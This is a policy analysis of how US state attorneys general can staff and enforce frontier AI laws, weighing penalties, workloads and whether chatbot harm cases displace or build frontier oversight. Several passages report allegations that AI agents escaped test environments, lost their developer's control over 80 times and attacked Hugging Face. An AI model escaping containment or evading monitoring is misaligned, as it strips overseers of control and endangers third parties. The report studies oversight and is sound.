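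Supporters of the law can reply that lying is risky for a developer even if the state never runs a test. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that SB 53 makes developers legally accountable for their own commitments. A developer can be penalized for a false statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, and the law protects employees who manage these risks if they report a violation. Suppose 30 of them know that a published safety report is false, and each has an independent 2% chance of telling the AG in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is about 45% (1 − 0.98^30). Few executives would accept those odds for long, particularly since customers or investors could also sue over the lie.

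This reply works well against a deliberate lie that many employees know about. It works less well if only two people know, since on the same assumption the yearly chance of a report falls to about 4%. It doesn't help at all when the company is honestly mistaken. If a badly designed test misses a dangerous ability, every employee may believe the published result and have nothing to report. SB 53 also excuses a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable under the circumstances. An outside check could find a faulty test that whistleblower protection and penalties could not reveal.

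Public commitments are also weak because the company writes them. Its lawyers will tend to prefer vague promises, which are hard to enforce, although New York at least requires frameworks to describe the company's methods "in detail". The criticism seems right about verification and standards, though it gives the law too little credit for discouraging outright lies.

### The penalties compared with revenue

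A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005%, the same proportion as a $4 fine for a person who earns $80,000 a year.

A developer that failed to report ten separate incidents would face a maximum penalty of $10 million in California and $28 million in New York or Illinois, where the maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Earlier proposals had much higher penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that SB 1047 tied its penalties to the cost of the computing used, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $500 million of computing, the maximum first penalty would have been $50 million. The RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

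The low maximum penalty also gives the state less reason to sue. Based on the figures in California's gambling request, a contested case costs the state between $1.6 million and $3.2 million, so the state would lose money on a suit over a single violation even if it won the maximum. An AG may sue anyway because the subject is important, but such a case has to compete with consumer cases that recover their costs.

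A $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a major release to comply with a law. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a one-month delay to finish safety tests could cost far more than the fine. Developers probably have more to fear from the publicity and from having to hand over internal records.

The penalty clauses don't mention injunctions either. An attorney general who learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model would probably have to ask a court to stop it under other law, as California is doing in its suit against OpenAI. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists the lack of any emergency response among SB 53's faults.

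### A small number of difficult cases

Few companies have both $500 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold. New York's list will give a better count, but suppose there are eight. Each year, each company sends the state four internal-risk summaries, updates its framework once and publishes reports on six new or modified models. That makes 88 documents in all. An expert who spent three working days on each would need 264 days, a little more than one person works in a year.

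Checking the documents would take much longer. If four people needed three months to examine one developer's records and repeat some of its tests, checking all eight developers every year would take eight person-years. Four more specialists might cover biology, cybersecurity and loss of control across all eight. With the one reader, that makes about 13 people, or $3.3 million a year at $250,000 per post. These are guesses, and the estimate for checking could easily be three times too low. Even then, the total would be about 29 people and $7.3 million a year, or around $900,000 per developer if the developers paid. That is less than 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that would qualify.

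New York City's department would have to examine thousands of employers to find out how many were ignoring the rule on hiring software. There are few large frontier developers, so an office overseeing them could examine every one each year and would be much more likely to find a violation. The small number also makes it harder to cite cost as an excuse for not requiring the office to check.

The work might still be heavy. OpenAI told the California AG's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK notes that these were the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a new law required companies to report such events and an expert spent 20 hours on each, one company's 80 events would take 1,600 hours. Eight companies with similar numbers would need about seven full-time experts just to read and sort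 the reports. A broader definition of an incident would give the state much better information only if the state also hired people to use it.

The office may also lose its best people to the developers it oversees. If half of the eight posts that California's AG requested for SB 53 went to lawyers, those four lawyers could handle two to four cases at once, based on the gambling ratio. They could probably handle fewer against a frontier developer, but with eight companies to watch, one well-prepared case every few years might be enough.

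## The argument that present-harm cases leave frontier duties unmonitored

A frontier developer's confidential reports to the state may never mention an injured person, while a chatbot case often starts with a grieving family and a transcript. According to the displacement argument, an attorney general with too few staff will work on the chatbot case and leave the reports unread. The argument has three premises:

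1. In the short run, an office has a fixed number of people who can work on AI.
2. Cases with identifiable victims, many complaints and quick results get those people's time first.
3. Nobody else checks whether frontier developers meet their duties.

If all three are true, the duties go unchecked until something goes wrong in public.

The argument also assumes that an office without chatbot cases would spend the spare time on frontier developers. That is far from certain, since none of the three frontier laws requires a state body to check that developers' reports are true. An office could close all its chatbot cases and still file the reports unread. The duties would then go unmonitored because of what the statutes omit, and moving staff away from chatbot cases would not help.

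### How fixed an office's capacity is

An office's capacity barely changes over a few months. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but the positions the AG requested for it were for the budget year that began in July, so for at least six months any work on the law fell to staff who already had other duties. Over several years an office can grow if legislators fund it. Budgets tend to follow mandates, but late and not reliably. California's legislators passed SB 53 but let SB 69, the bill to build AI expertise across the AG's department, die in committee.

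It also matters whether the legislature reserves money for a particular law. Suppose an office has ten people for AI work, and chatbot complaints would keep eight of them busy. If all ten can work on any case, two remain for frontier developers. If the legislature has reserved four posts for the frontier law, six people handle the chatbot cases and some of the complaints have to wait.

New York will have both arrangements. Developers' fees pay for the office in the Department of Financial Services that receives their reports, so chatbot cases can't use up its staff. But the AG brings the lawsuits, and the AG's new ASSET Unit is responsible for both the RAISE Act and the companion-chatbot rules. Chatbot cases are therefore more likely to delay a RAISE Act investigation or lawsuit than the reading of reports. California requested its posts specifically for SB 53, which should protect them,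 though managers could still reassign staff temporarily and then extend the reassignment.

### The cost of defending state laws

AG offices also have to defend state AI laws in court, which takes lawyers' time and produces no enforcement. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the main federal attempts to pre-empt, or override, those laws has become a statute.

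| Date | Federal action | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, part of a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which orders challenges to state AI laws | Justice Department set up a task force |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to override burdensome state laws | No statute |
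| June 2026 | House discussion draft with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models | Gave way to a narrower bill |
| July 2026 | FTC proposal that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, on developers of the largest models | One of its two main authors is rewriting it |

The executive order led most directly to lawsuits. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo of January 9, set up a group whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. The group may argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is overridden by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department was due to send it a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, according to Axios' *Justice Department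 joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order also made states with such laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would go to court if the administration withdrew funds, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches “task force” to attack state regulation of AI*.

Colorado was also the first state to face the Justice Department in court over an AI law, as far as the law firm Proskauer could tell in *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law*, xAI, which brought the suit, argued that the act would force it to change what its chatbot Grok says and would regulate conduct outside Colorado. The department argued that the act required companies to discriminate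 by race and sex. Weiser's lawyers had to prepare for all three constitutional claims, but the legislature replaced the act before they had to argue them to a ruling. The replacement saved the lawyers a good deal of time, but it is a weaker law.

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, has had to do more work. In May the state banned AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists what followed. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order on July 29. Ellison's office filed its opposition two days later, and the judge denied xAI's request the same day. On August 19 the office asked the court to dismiss the case. By then the Justice Department had also filed in support of xAI, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*.

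On September 4 the judge refused to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge wrote that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). xAI appealed that day, and on October 2 an appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

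If we guess that the work in the lower court took 500 lawyer hours and the appeal takes another 400, defending this law will take 900 hours, or half a lawyer's working year. For an office with five technology lawyers, that would be a tenth of their time. But in many offices other lawyers would do most of the work, since those who defend the state's statutes usually don't work in consumer protection. The technology lawyers would mainly explain how the products work and what the law was meant to stop.

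California's large bill for disputes with the federal government doesn't measure this cost either, because it covers the year to June 2025, before the executive order was issued.

Neither Colorado nor Minnesota has a frontier law, so these two cases can't have taken staff away from frontier oversight. The burden of defending a lawsuit would be relevant to the displacement argument if the task force sued California, New York or Illinois, particularly over a present-harm law, because the same office would then have to defend that law while enforcing the state's frontier law.

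### What Congress may do to the frontier laws

Uncertainty about Congress may affect an office's priorities more than the lawsuits do. The June draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) says it covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The state frontier laws cover the same developers and much the same duties.

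The bill would keep general state law and protections for minors, so an AG could still bring a consumer-protection case over a chatbot, but the bill might pre-empt a frontier duty. A unit head who hires a biologist to read safety reports risks Congress making the job pointless within a year or two. A lawyer who can sue over deceptive advertising is a safer hire. The prospect of pre-emption could therefore push an office toward present-harm cases even if Congress never passes the bill.

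That risk has probably fallen since the November elections, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, an approach she calls "floor preemption".

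A federal floor would protect the stricter state laws but could give AGs' lawyers more legal questions to argue. Suppose federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did, but covered more kinds of incident than New York's law, which has a 72-hour deadline. A developer could argue that New York's law is weaker overall and therefore void, and a court would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. The full text of Trahan's version, which might settle this, is not yet public.

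### The state suits against OpenAI

An elected AG has reasons to put cases with visible victims first. Voters understand these cases, families and journalists ask about them, and evidence may already exist. In Florida, prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University before they opened a criminal investigation. They didn't need a technologist or access to OpenAI's systems to read them.

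Florida then became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. The complaint also names its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. It alleges that OpenAI and Altman ignored safety warnings and assured users that a product was safe when it encouraged self-harm and violence. OpenAI has denied that its products are connected to the allegations, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

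On October 14 eight more states sued, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They rely on consumer-protection law and on public nuisance, the legal claim that someone is endangering the community's health or safety. Nebraska also cites a law on the design of online services for children. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, said the states would not "hold our breath" for Congress.

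The table sorts the allegations against OpenAI by kind of harm. It includes California's November 2026 suit, which concerns loss of control over AI agents. The right-hand column lists the evidence an office could find without the company's cooperation.

| Harm alleged | States | Evidence visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm or violence | Florida and the eight states | Chat logs, families' own lawsuits |
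| Dangerous advice or errors | Florida and the eight states | Conversations that an investigator can repeat |
| Collecting children's data without safeguards | Florida and some of the eight | Sign-up pages, privacy policies |
| Misleading claims about safety | Florida, the eight states and California | Advertisements, public statements |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | California; the eight cite such incidents in support | Announcements by the companies and their victims |
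| Breach of a frontier law | None reported | Very little |

A count of suits against all AI developers would be higher and would include, for example, Pennsylvania's case over the chatbot that posed as a psychiatrist.

Nine of these ten suits are mainly about harm to users, and none is reported to enforce a frontier law. But the nine suits brought by Florida and the eight states don't support the displacement argument, because those states have no frontier law to monitor. If each suit takes one to two lawyers, as California's gambling cases do, the nine will occupy 9 to 18 lawyers without reducing staff in the three states that have frontier laws.

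California was the only state with a frontier law in force in 2026, and its suit against OpenAI is about the conduct of frontier models. One case is too few to establish a pattern, but this one counts against the displacement argument.

The October suits also go well beyond chatbot safety. According to the news agency Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. A present-harm case can therefore lead to a frontier duty, and winning it would create a new monitoring problem. Someone would have to decide whether a model still in training is aligned, and AI researchers don't agree on how to test that. A county court judge would have to rely on experts, and the state would have to pay for its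 own.

These suits were quick to file but are unlikely to produce "quick results." A contested case may last around three years, and an AG who has sued a well-known company over teenagers' deaths can hardly drop the case when something else becomes urgent. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won the AG's offices in November in Iowa and Kansas, two of the eight plaintiff states. The new AGs will inherit the suits and may want different priorities, but much of their technology lawyers' time is already committed. If one of those states passes a frontier law in 2027, the suits could realistically displace work on enforcing it.

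### California's stated priorities

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told TheWrap that his office was looking "very closely" at the frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic after both issued safety warnings. He called it "a top priority" and "all hands on deck", and said the office was examining the attack on Hugging Face. In the same interview, he said the public needs protection from catastrophic risk and from chatbots that teach children to kill themselves. He evidently thinks an office can address both.

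An attorney general can say this at a conference without reassigning any lawyers, so the statement alone is weak evidence. But Bonta sued OpenAI two months later, which suggests he meant it. If "all hands" was literally true, frontier work may have displaced present-harm cases for a while, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

Supporters of the displacement argument can fairly reply that they would expect an energetic response after an incident, because they claim that frontier duties go unchecked until something goes wrong. OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face incident in July, and the companies' own warnings had prompted Bonta's remarks. In the lawsuit, Bonta says that the true extent of OpenAI's violations "is unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted by the Associated Press. A state that had been monitoring the company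 closely ought to know more than that. However, lawyers often write such sentences to justify a demand for documents, so this one is weak evidence that nobody was watching.

### Why the docket is a poor measure of monitoring

Effective monitoring may never lead to a lawsuit. An official might read a safety report, ask the developer why it omitted a test, and receive the missing results a week later, all without going to court. The state's subpoenas usually stay confidential, as do incident reports under SB 53.

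The exchanges between OpenAI and California show that a good deal of supervision can happen without appearing on a court docket. If the state had not sued, the public might not have heard about the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI had reported to Bonta's office. The company says it has shared information with the office and will continue to do so. These exchanges do not prove, however, that the office was checking developers before July.

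The absence of frontier cases is only weak evidence that an office is ignoring developers' reports, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the office is checking the reports closely and that it is ignoring them. Because there are few frontier developers, even a careful office might have only a 10% chance of filing a frontier case in a given year, compared with perhaps 2% for an office that ignores the reports. After a year without a case, the observer should lower the probability of careful checking from 50% to about 48%. Three such years would lower it only to about 44%.

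A case that follows a public disaster is also weak evidence, because a careful office and a careless one would both probably sue. A case, or even a letter, about a problem the developer had not yet disclosed publicly would be stronger evidence.

### Who else watches frontier developers

Several other bodies look at the same companies, though with different powers and for different purposes.

| Body | What it can see | Can it compel disclosure? | What state AGs receive |
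|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Documents on safety incidents, privacy and safeguards | Yes | Nothing automatically |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, US Commerce Department | What developers agree to show it | No | Nothing automatically |
| EU AI Office | Notices about models in training, safety frameworks, model reports, serious incidents | Yes | Nothing automatically |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to let it test | No | Published findings |

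The FTC's work overlaps most directly with that of the states. It confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. In mid-October it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and it plans to question third parties later, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Those documents could contain some of the information a state would seek about a false safety report.

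But *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the inquiry is about risks to consumers. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violation. It doesn't enforce SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so it has no reason to compare a developer's conduct with the framework the developer published under those laws. The developer's duties also continue with every new model after an investigation ends.

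The FTC may give documents to state law-enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, but it doesn't have to. Its relations with the states may be awkward because in July the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a statement that federal law overrides state AI laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says the FTC has no authority to impose that view. The commission and the states have long worked together on ordinary consumer fraud, so cooperation is possible, but a state would be unwise to rely on it.

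The Justice Department has set up a task force, separate from the one that challenges state laws, to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Prosecuting people who misuse a model is valuable, but it doesn't show whether the developer tested the model properly.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation comes closer to technical monitoring and already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. The June draft in Congress would have given the center $300 million over three years and required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have required incident reports to both federal and state regulators, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). With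 these measures, the states could have left much of the checking to others, but the draft would also have moved their frontier laws to the federal level.

### The EU's AI Office

Among the foreign bodies, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal claim to regular information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes when the office receives it. A developer must notify the office when it expects a model in training to cross the threshold for "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer then submits its safety framework. By the time it puts the model on the market, it must normally supply a report on the model's test results and safeguards, though it may be allowed up to 15 more business days. It must also report serious incidents causally linked to the model.

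This is more than California requires, because the AI Office learns about a model before the developer finishes training it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the code. Meta has not, but the underlying EU law still applies to it.

State officials would recognize the system's weaknesses. Developers choose the tests and safeguards that they consider "appropriate" and then justify the choice, which makes enforcement difficult. When an AI agent causes damage through a chain of other software, nobody may be able to show that the model caused it. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that overseeing agents effectively takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to provide. The reports center on models that companies put on the EU market, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the full model report is due, a period that California's confidential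 summaries are meant to cover.

The EU's AI Act requires the AI Office to keep what it learns confidential. The European Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement, and a state could ask for one. Without an agreement, a state attorney general might know less than EU officials about a model that a San Francisco company trained.

### Tests in the UK and private lawsuits

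Unlike the states, the UK's AI Security Institute has researchers who test frontier models themselves, often before release. But it is not a regulator. Developers give it access by agreement, and it can't fine a company that refuses. It publishes some of its findings, which an AG's technologist could compare with a developer's own safety report. If the institute easily got around a safeguard that the developer had described as strong, the state would have a good reason to send a subpoena.

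Private groups may also uncover information through lawsuits. On November 12, online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing new models, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). If the case survives long enough, the groups can demand internal documents, and some may become public. This would probably take years, and the information uncovered would depend on what the plaintiffs thought to ask for.

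The premise that nobody else monitors developers is therefore literally false. Foreign monitoring can also make a model safer in the US, even without any exchange of information, because a developer that fixes a safeguard for the AI Office will usually keep the fix in the version it sells to Americans. But none of these bodies checks whether a developer has complied with a state's law. A company could satisfy all of them and still send California a misleading summary of the risks from an internal model, and only the state could act.

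### What would confirm or refute the argument

The most convincing evidence that present-harm cases displace frontier monitoring would be an incident report that nobody followed up because the people assigned to it were busy with chatbot cases. An unanswered report is not enough by itself, because the office might have read it and sensibly decided that it needed no answer, or might never have assigned anyone to read it.

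California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish an anonymized summary in January, which may give the number of reports received without describing what anyone did about them. To test the argument, the state would also need to record when each report arrived, when an official first contacted the developer, and whether anyone asked for records. It could publish those dates without naming a company. The AG's department could add the hours its staff spent on SB 53 each month, since it already counts the hours it spends on federal disputes.

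If follow-up is prompt in quiet months but slows after the office files a large chatbot suit, that would support the displacement argument. If it is slow all year, the more likely causes are that the office lacks the skill to check or has no duty to. If it stays prompt while the office has several chatbot cases in court, the argument is wrong about that office.

Suppose the office receives 12 reports in a year, six before it files a big chatbot suit and six after. Staff contact the developer within a week about five of the first six reports but only one of the last six. If the suit made no difference, a drop at least that large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. That would be fairly strong evidence that the suit made a difference, though an investigator would still have to rule out other explanations, such as the resignation of the office's only technologist.

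A state may receive only one or two reports a year, too few for such statistics to be useful, so someone will have to examine the individual files. The New York State Comptroller's auditors did much the same when they repeated the city's checks under its hiring law. A state auditor with access to the confidential reports could identify the questions a competent reader would have asked the developer, then check whether anyone asked them.

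## The argument that present-harm cases build skills for frontier oversight

According to the learning argument, an attorney general's office that brings cases over present harms will be better at overseeing the developers of the most capable models. A lawyer who has spent two years suing a chatbot company, for example, knows which records AI developers keep, how their engineers discuss a fault, and which experts can explain software to a judge.

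The argument holds only if present-harm cases leave an office with something it would otherwise lack, such as experienced lawyers, new posts or a useful court ruling. These gains must also help against a frontier developer, and the office must still have them when it needs them, perhaps years later. If the two people who handled a hiring-software case leave, the office keeps very little of what it learned.

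The learning argument and the displacement argument can both be right, because a case can take lawyers away from frontier work this year and make them better at it later. Suppose a chatbot case takes 1,000 lawyer hours, and the experience would save 20% of the 6,000 hours that a contested frontier case takes. If there is a 30% chance that the office brings such a case while the same lawyers are still there, the expected saving is 360 hours, about a third of the time spent on the chatbot case. These figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, training alone is a poor reason to sue a chatbot company. The office sues to protect the chatbot's users, and the training is an additional benefit.

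### Skills that carry over

A state attorney general can subpoena a frontier developer even if the state has no frontier law. Alabama has none, but the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), addressed to OpenAI, rests on the state's deceptive-practices act. Experience with present-harm cases mainly helps investigators ask better questions. An investigator who has asked a chatbot operator for its log of flagged conversations will think to ask a frontier developer for its log of monitoring alerts and the names of the people who read them.

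Lawyers also learn to read a company's internal records. By August 2025 California was suing Meta and TikTok, claiming that they had deliberately designed their services to addict young people, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. To prove intent, the lawyers have to work out who knew about a problem, and when, from messages between managers and engineers. They would ask the same questions about an AI developer whose engineers had warned that a test environment was insecure.

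The skill that carries over most directly is proving that a safety claim was deceptive. Texas challenged the error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised for its medical software, and a state can likewise challenge a frontier developer's promise to test its models under constant supervision. The state may have more trouble showing that the promise mattered to anyone. A hospital chooses medical software partly by its error rate, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals has probably never thought about how OpenAI isolates its research models.

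Knowledge of the company carries over only in part. After a chatbot investigation, the office knows who makes decisions at the company and how its lawyers negotiate. But the employees who design safeguards for teenagers are probably not the ones who secure the research systems, so the office may have to start again with new people.

### Skills that may not

Testing a model's capabilities is different from testing a chatbot's suicide protocol, where anyone can see whether the user received a crisis number. To find out whether a model can break into a secure server, the tester has to get the model to perform at its best, which takes the right tools, instructions and computing budget. If an investigator fails in all 200 attempts, the success rate with that method is probably below 1.5%, but a better-equipped tester might succeed 40% of the time with the same model.

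Reviewing a developer's security also takes training that consumer lawyers don't have. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face took one recorded action a minute for two and a half days, their logs would hold about 2.5 million entries. A lawyer skilled at reading chat transcripts could not tell from them how the agents got out of their environment, or whether an ordinary precaution would have stopped them. The office would need a security engineer, preferably one who has built such an environment.

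Present-harm cases probably do least to prepare officials to judge a model before its release. A consumer case starts with an injury and works back to the cause. An unreleased model has caused no injury yet, so an official has to estimate what people could do with it and how likely they are to do it, and trial lawyers have no particular advantage at this.

An office can hire outside experts for all three tasks. Its earlier cases do help here, because the office will have learned which experts answer clearly under cross-examination and how to tell a careful test report from a careless one.

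### Colorado's technology unit

Colorado's office has grown roughly as the learning argument predicts. It started with two privacy posts. The people in them wrote the detailed rules under the state's privacy law and then began enforcing it. In January 2025 the work became part of a technology unit with three attorneys, a cybersecurity fellow and a post for a technologist.

Colorado went from two posts to five, one of which was still vacant six months later. Lawsuits can hardly have caused much of the increase, since other states brought most of the public cases under state privacy laws. The growth seems to have come from administering a law, which involved writing rules and questioning companies in private. Colorado's record is therefore stronger evidence that present-harm laws build capacity than that present-harm cases do.

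Similarly, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) connects these plans with the many AI laws the state had just passed. Most of those laws had not yet taken effect, so the plans can't have been a response to cases under them.

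Experience with an earlier privacy rulemaking probably helped Colorado's office in 2026, when it wrote its rules on automated decisions and chatbots in about six months. Staff who had worked on the privacy rules would have known how to draft a definition that companies can't easily avoid and how to deal with hundreds of pages of objections.

But the unit hasn't used its skills on a frontier developer, because Colorado has no frontier law. Of the five posts, only the cybersecurity fellow and the technologist are likely to have skills close to those needed to check a safety report. Fellowships are usually temporary. The office advertised for a technologist with broad experience, who could help with many cases but might not know how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

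### How attorneys general learned privacy enforcement

In *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016), the law professor Danielle Citron studied how AGs had taught themselves about privacy, an earlier technical subject. She interviewed AGs and their current and former staff, and obtained documents from offices around the country through public-records requests.

Citron found that AGs had often moved faster on privacy than federal agencies. They began with their general consumer-protection statutes, treating a broken privacy promise as an ordinary deceptive practice. Some offices then assigned privacy to specialists, and states shared work in joint investigations. AGs also used persuasion. In 2012 Kamala Harris, then California's AG, got six companies that ran app stores, including Apple and Google, to agree to show an app's privacy policy before a user downloads it. She set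 up a privacy unit the same year.

If AI follows the same course, today's chatbot deception cases will train the specialists who oversee frontier developers in the 2030s. This is plausible, since the same offices and often the same lawyers are involved. Citron's study also weakens the claim that attorneys general cannot master a technical subject.

The study has limits as evidence, though. Officials describing their own work have reason to make it sound effective, and Citron herself had advised Harris's office. Offices that never developed privacy expertise also had less to tell her. Virginia, where four people now enforce three privacy laws, may be more typical than California.

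Privacy was also easier to learn from outside a company, since an investigator could compare a published policy with the data an app sent out. Many states require companies to report data breaches to the AG, which gives the office a steady supply of examples. Frontier developers' incident reports could serve the same purpose, but in California they go to the Office of Emergency Services, which doesn't have to pass them on. The AG's lawyers may therefore miss much of the practice that breach reports gave them in privacy.

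### California and OpenAI before the attack

California is the best test of the learning argument, because its AG dealt with OpenAI over child safety before suing it over frontier development.

| Date | Step | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Letter to 12 AI companies, with 44 other AGs | Sexualized conversations with children |
| September 2025 | Letter to OpenAI's board, with Delaware's AG | Deaths linked to chatbots; OpenAI's restructuring |
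| October 2025 | Agreement on the restructuring | Control of the company; safety commitments |
| September 2026 | Formal investigation | The Hugging Face attack |
| End of September 2026 | Investigative subpoena | Cybersecurity incidents more broadly |
| November 16, 2026 | Lawsuit | Testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards |

The recipients of the August 2025 letter included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the office was already in contact with most of the companies that matter for frontier oversight. But a letter requires little investigation. The AGs were reacting to news reports, and they didn't need to know how the models worked to object to sexual conversations with children.

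The September letter had more legal force because AGs supervise charities. OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit headquartered in California and wanted to restructure its business, so Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings could tell the board that the plan "is subject to review", as Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?* describes. They had spent months on that review and met the company's lawyers in Wilmington that week, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In the letter, they cited the suicide of a young Californian and a murder-suicide in Connecticut as evidence that the company's safeguards had failed.

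This is a clear example of present-harm work helping with frontier oversight. The AGs used what they had learned about chatbots in a negotiation over who would control a frontier developer and under what conditions. But their leverage came from charity law, which they could not use in the same way against Google or Meta.

Bonta also spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that Bonta came away "encouraged" and thought the company was working urgently to make ChatGPT safer for children. Fourteen months later he sued OpenAI over what he called a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. Both judgments may have been right if OpenAI took more care with its public chatbot than with its research systems. Or the meetings may have made him too trusting, which is a risk whenever an official gets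 to know a company mainly through its executives.

The restructuring agreement is binding and includes security commitments. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, one of them is an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model. The state could therefore enforce these commitments and question the committee without relying on SB 53, California's frontier law. The agents still escaped nine months later. If the committee reviews a model only shortly before release, it could not have stopped an experimental model from escaping during tests.

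The Economic Security Project, a campaign group, has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement and evaluate whether the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI is independent enough. The group's main concern is the charity's assets, but the evaluation would also show how closely the state had been monitoring the safety commitments.

### The investigation and the lawsuit

Bonta opened the formal investigation in early September 2026 and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI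 over incidents involving its AI models*.

The state sued about seven weeks later. The filing is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight state lawyers. The same department requested only two for its gambling cases, though some of the eight are supervisors and all of them presumably have other work.

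Much of the case is about deception. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while removing safeguards for experiments and continuing to test despite evidence that the environments could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape for weeks. This kind of case is familiar to consumer-protection lawyers because it compares a company's promises with its conduct.

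The other claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the damage unsafe testing could do to companies, government bodies and anyone who goes online outweighs its value to society. To win this claim, the state will probably have to show what safe testing would have looked like. A chatbot case does little to prepare lawyers for that, and they will need security engineers as witnesses.

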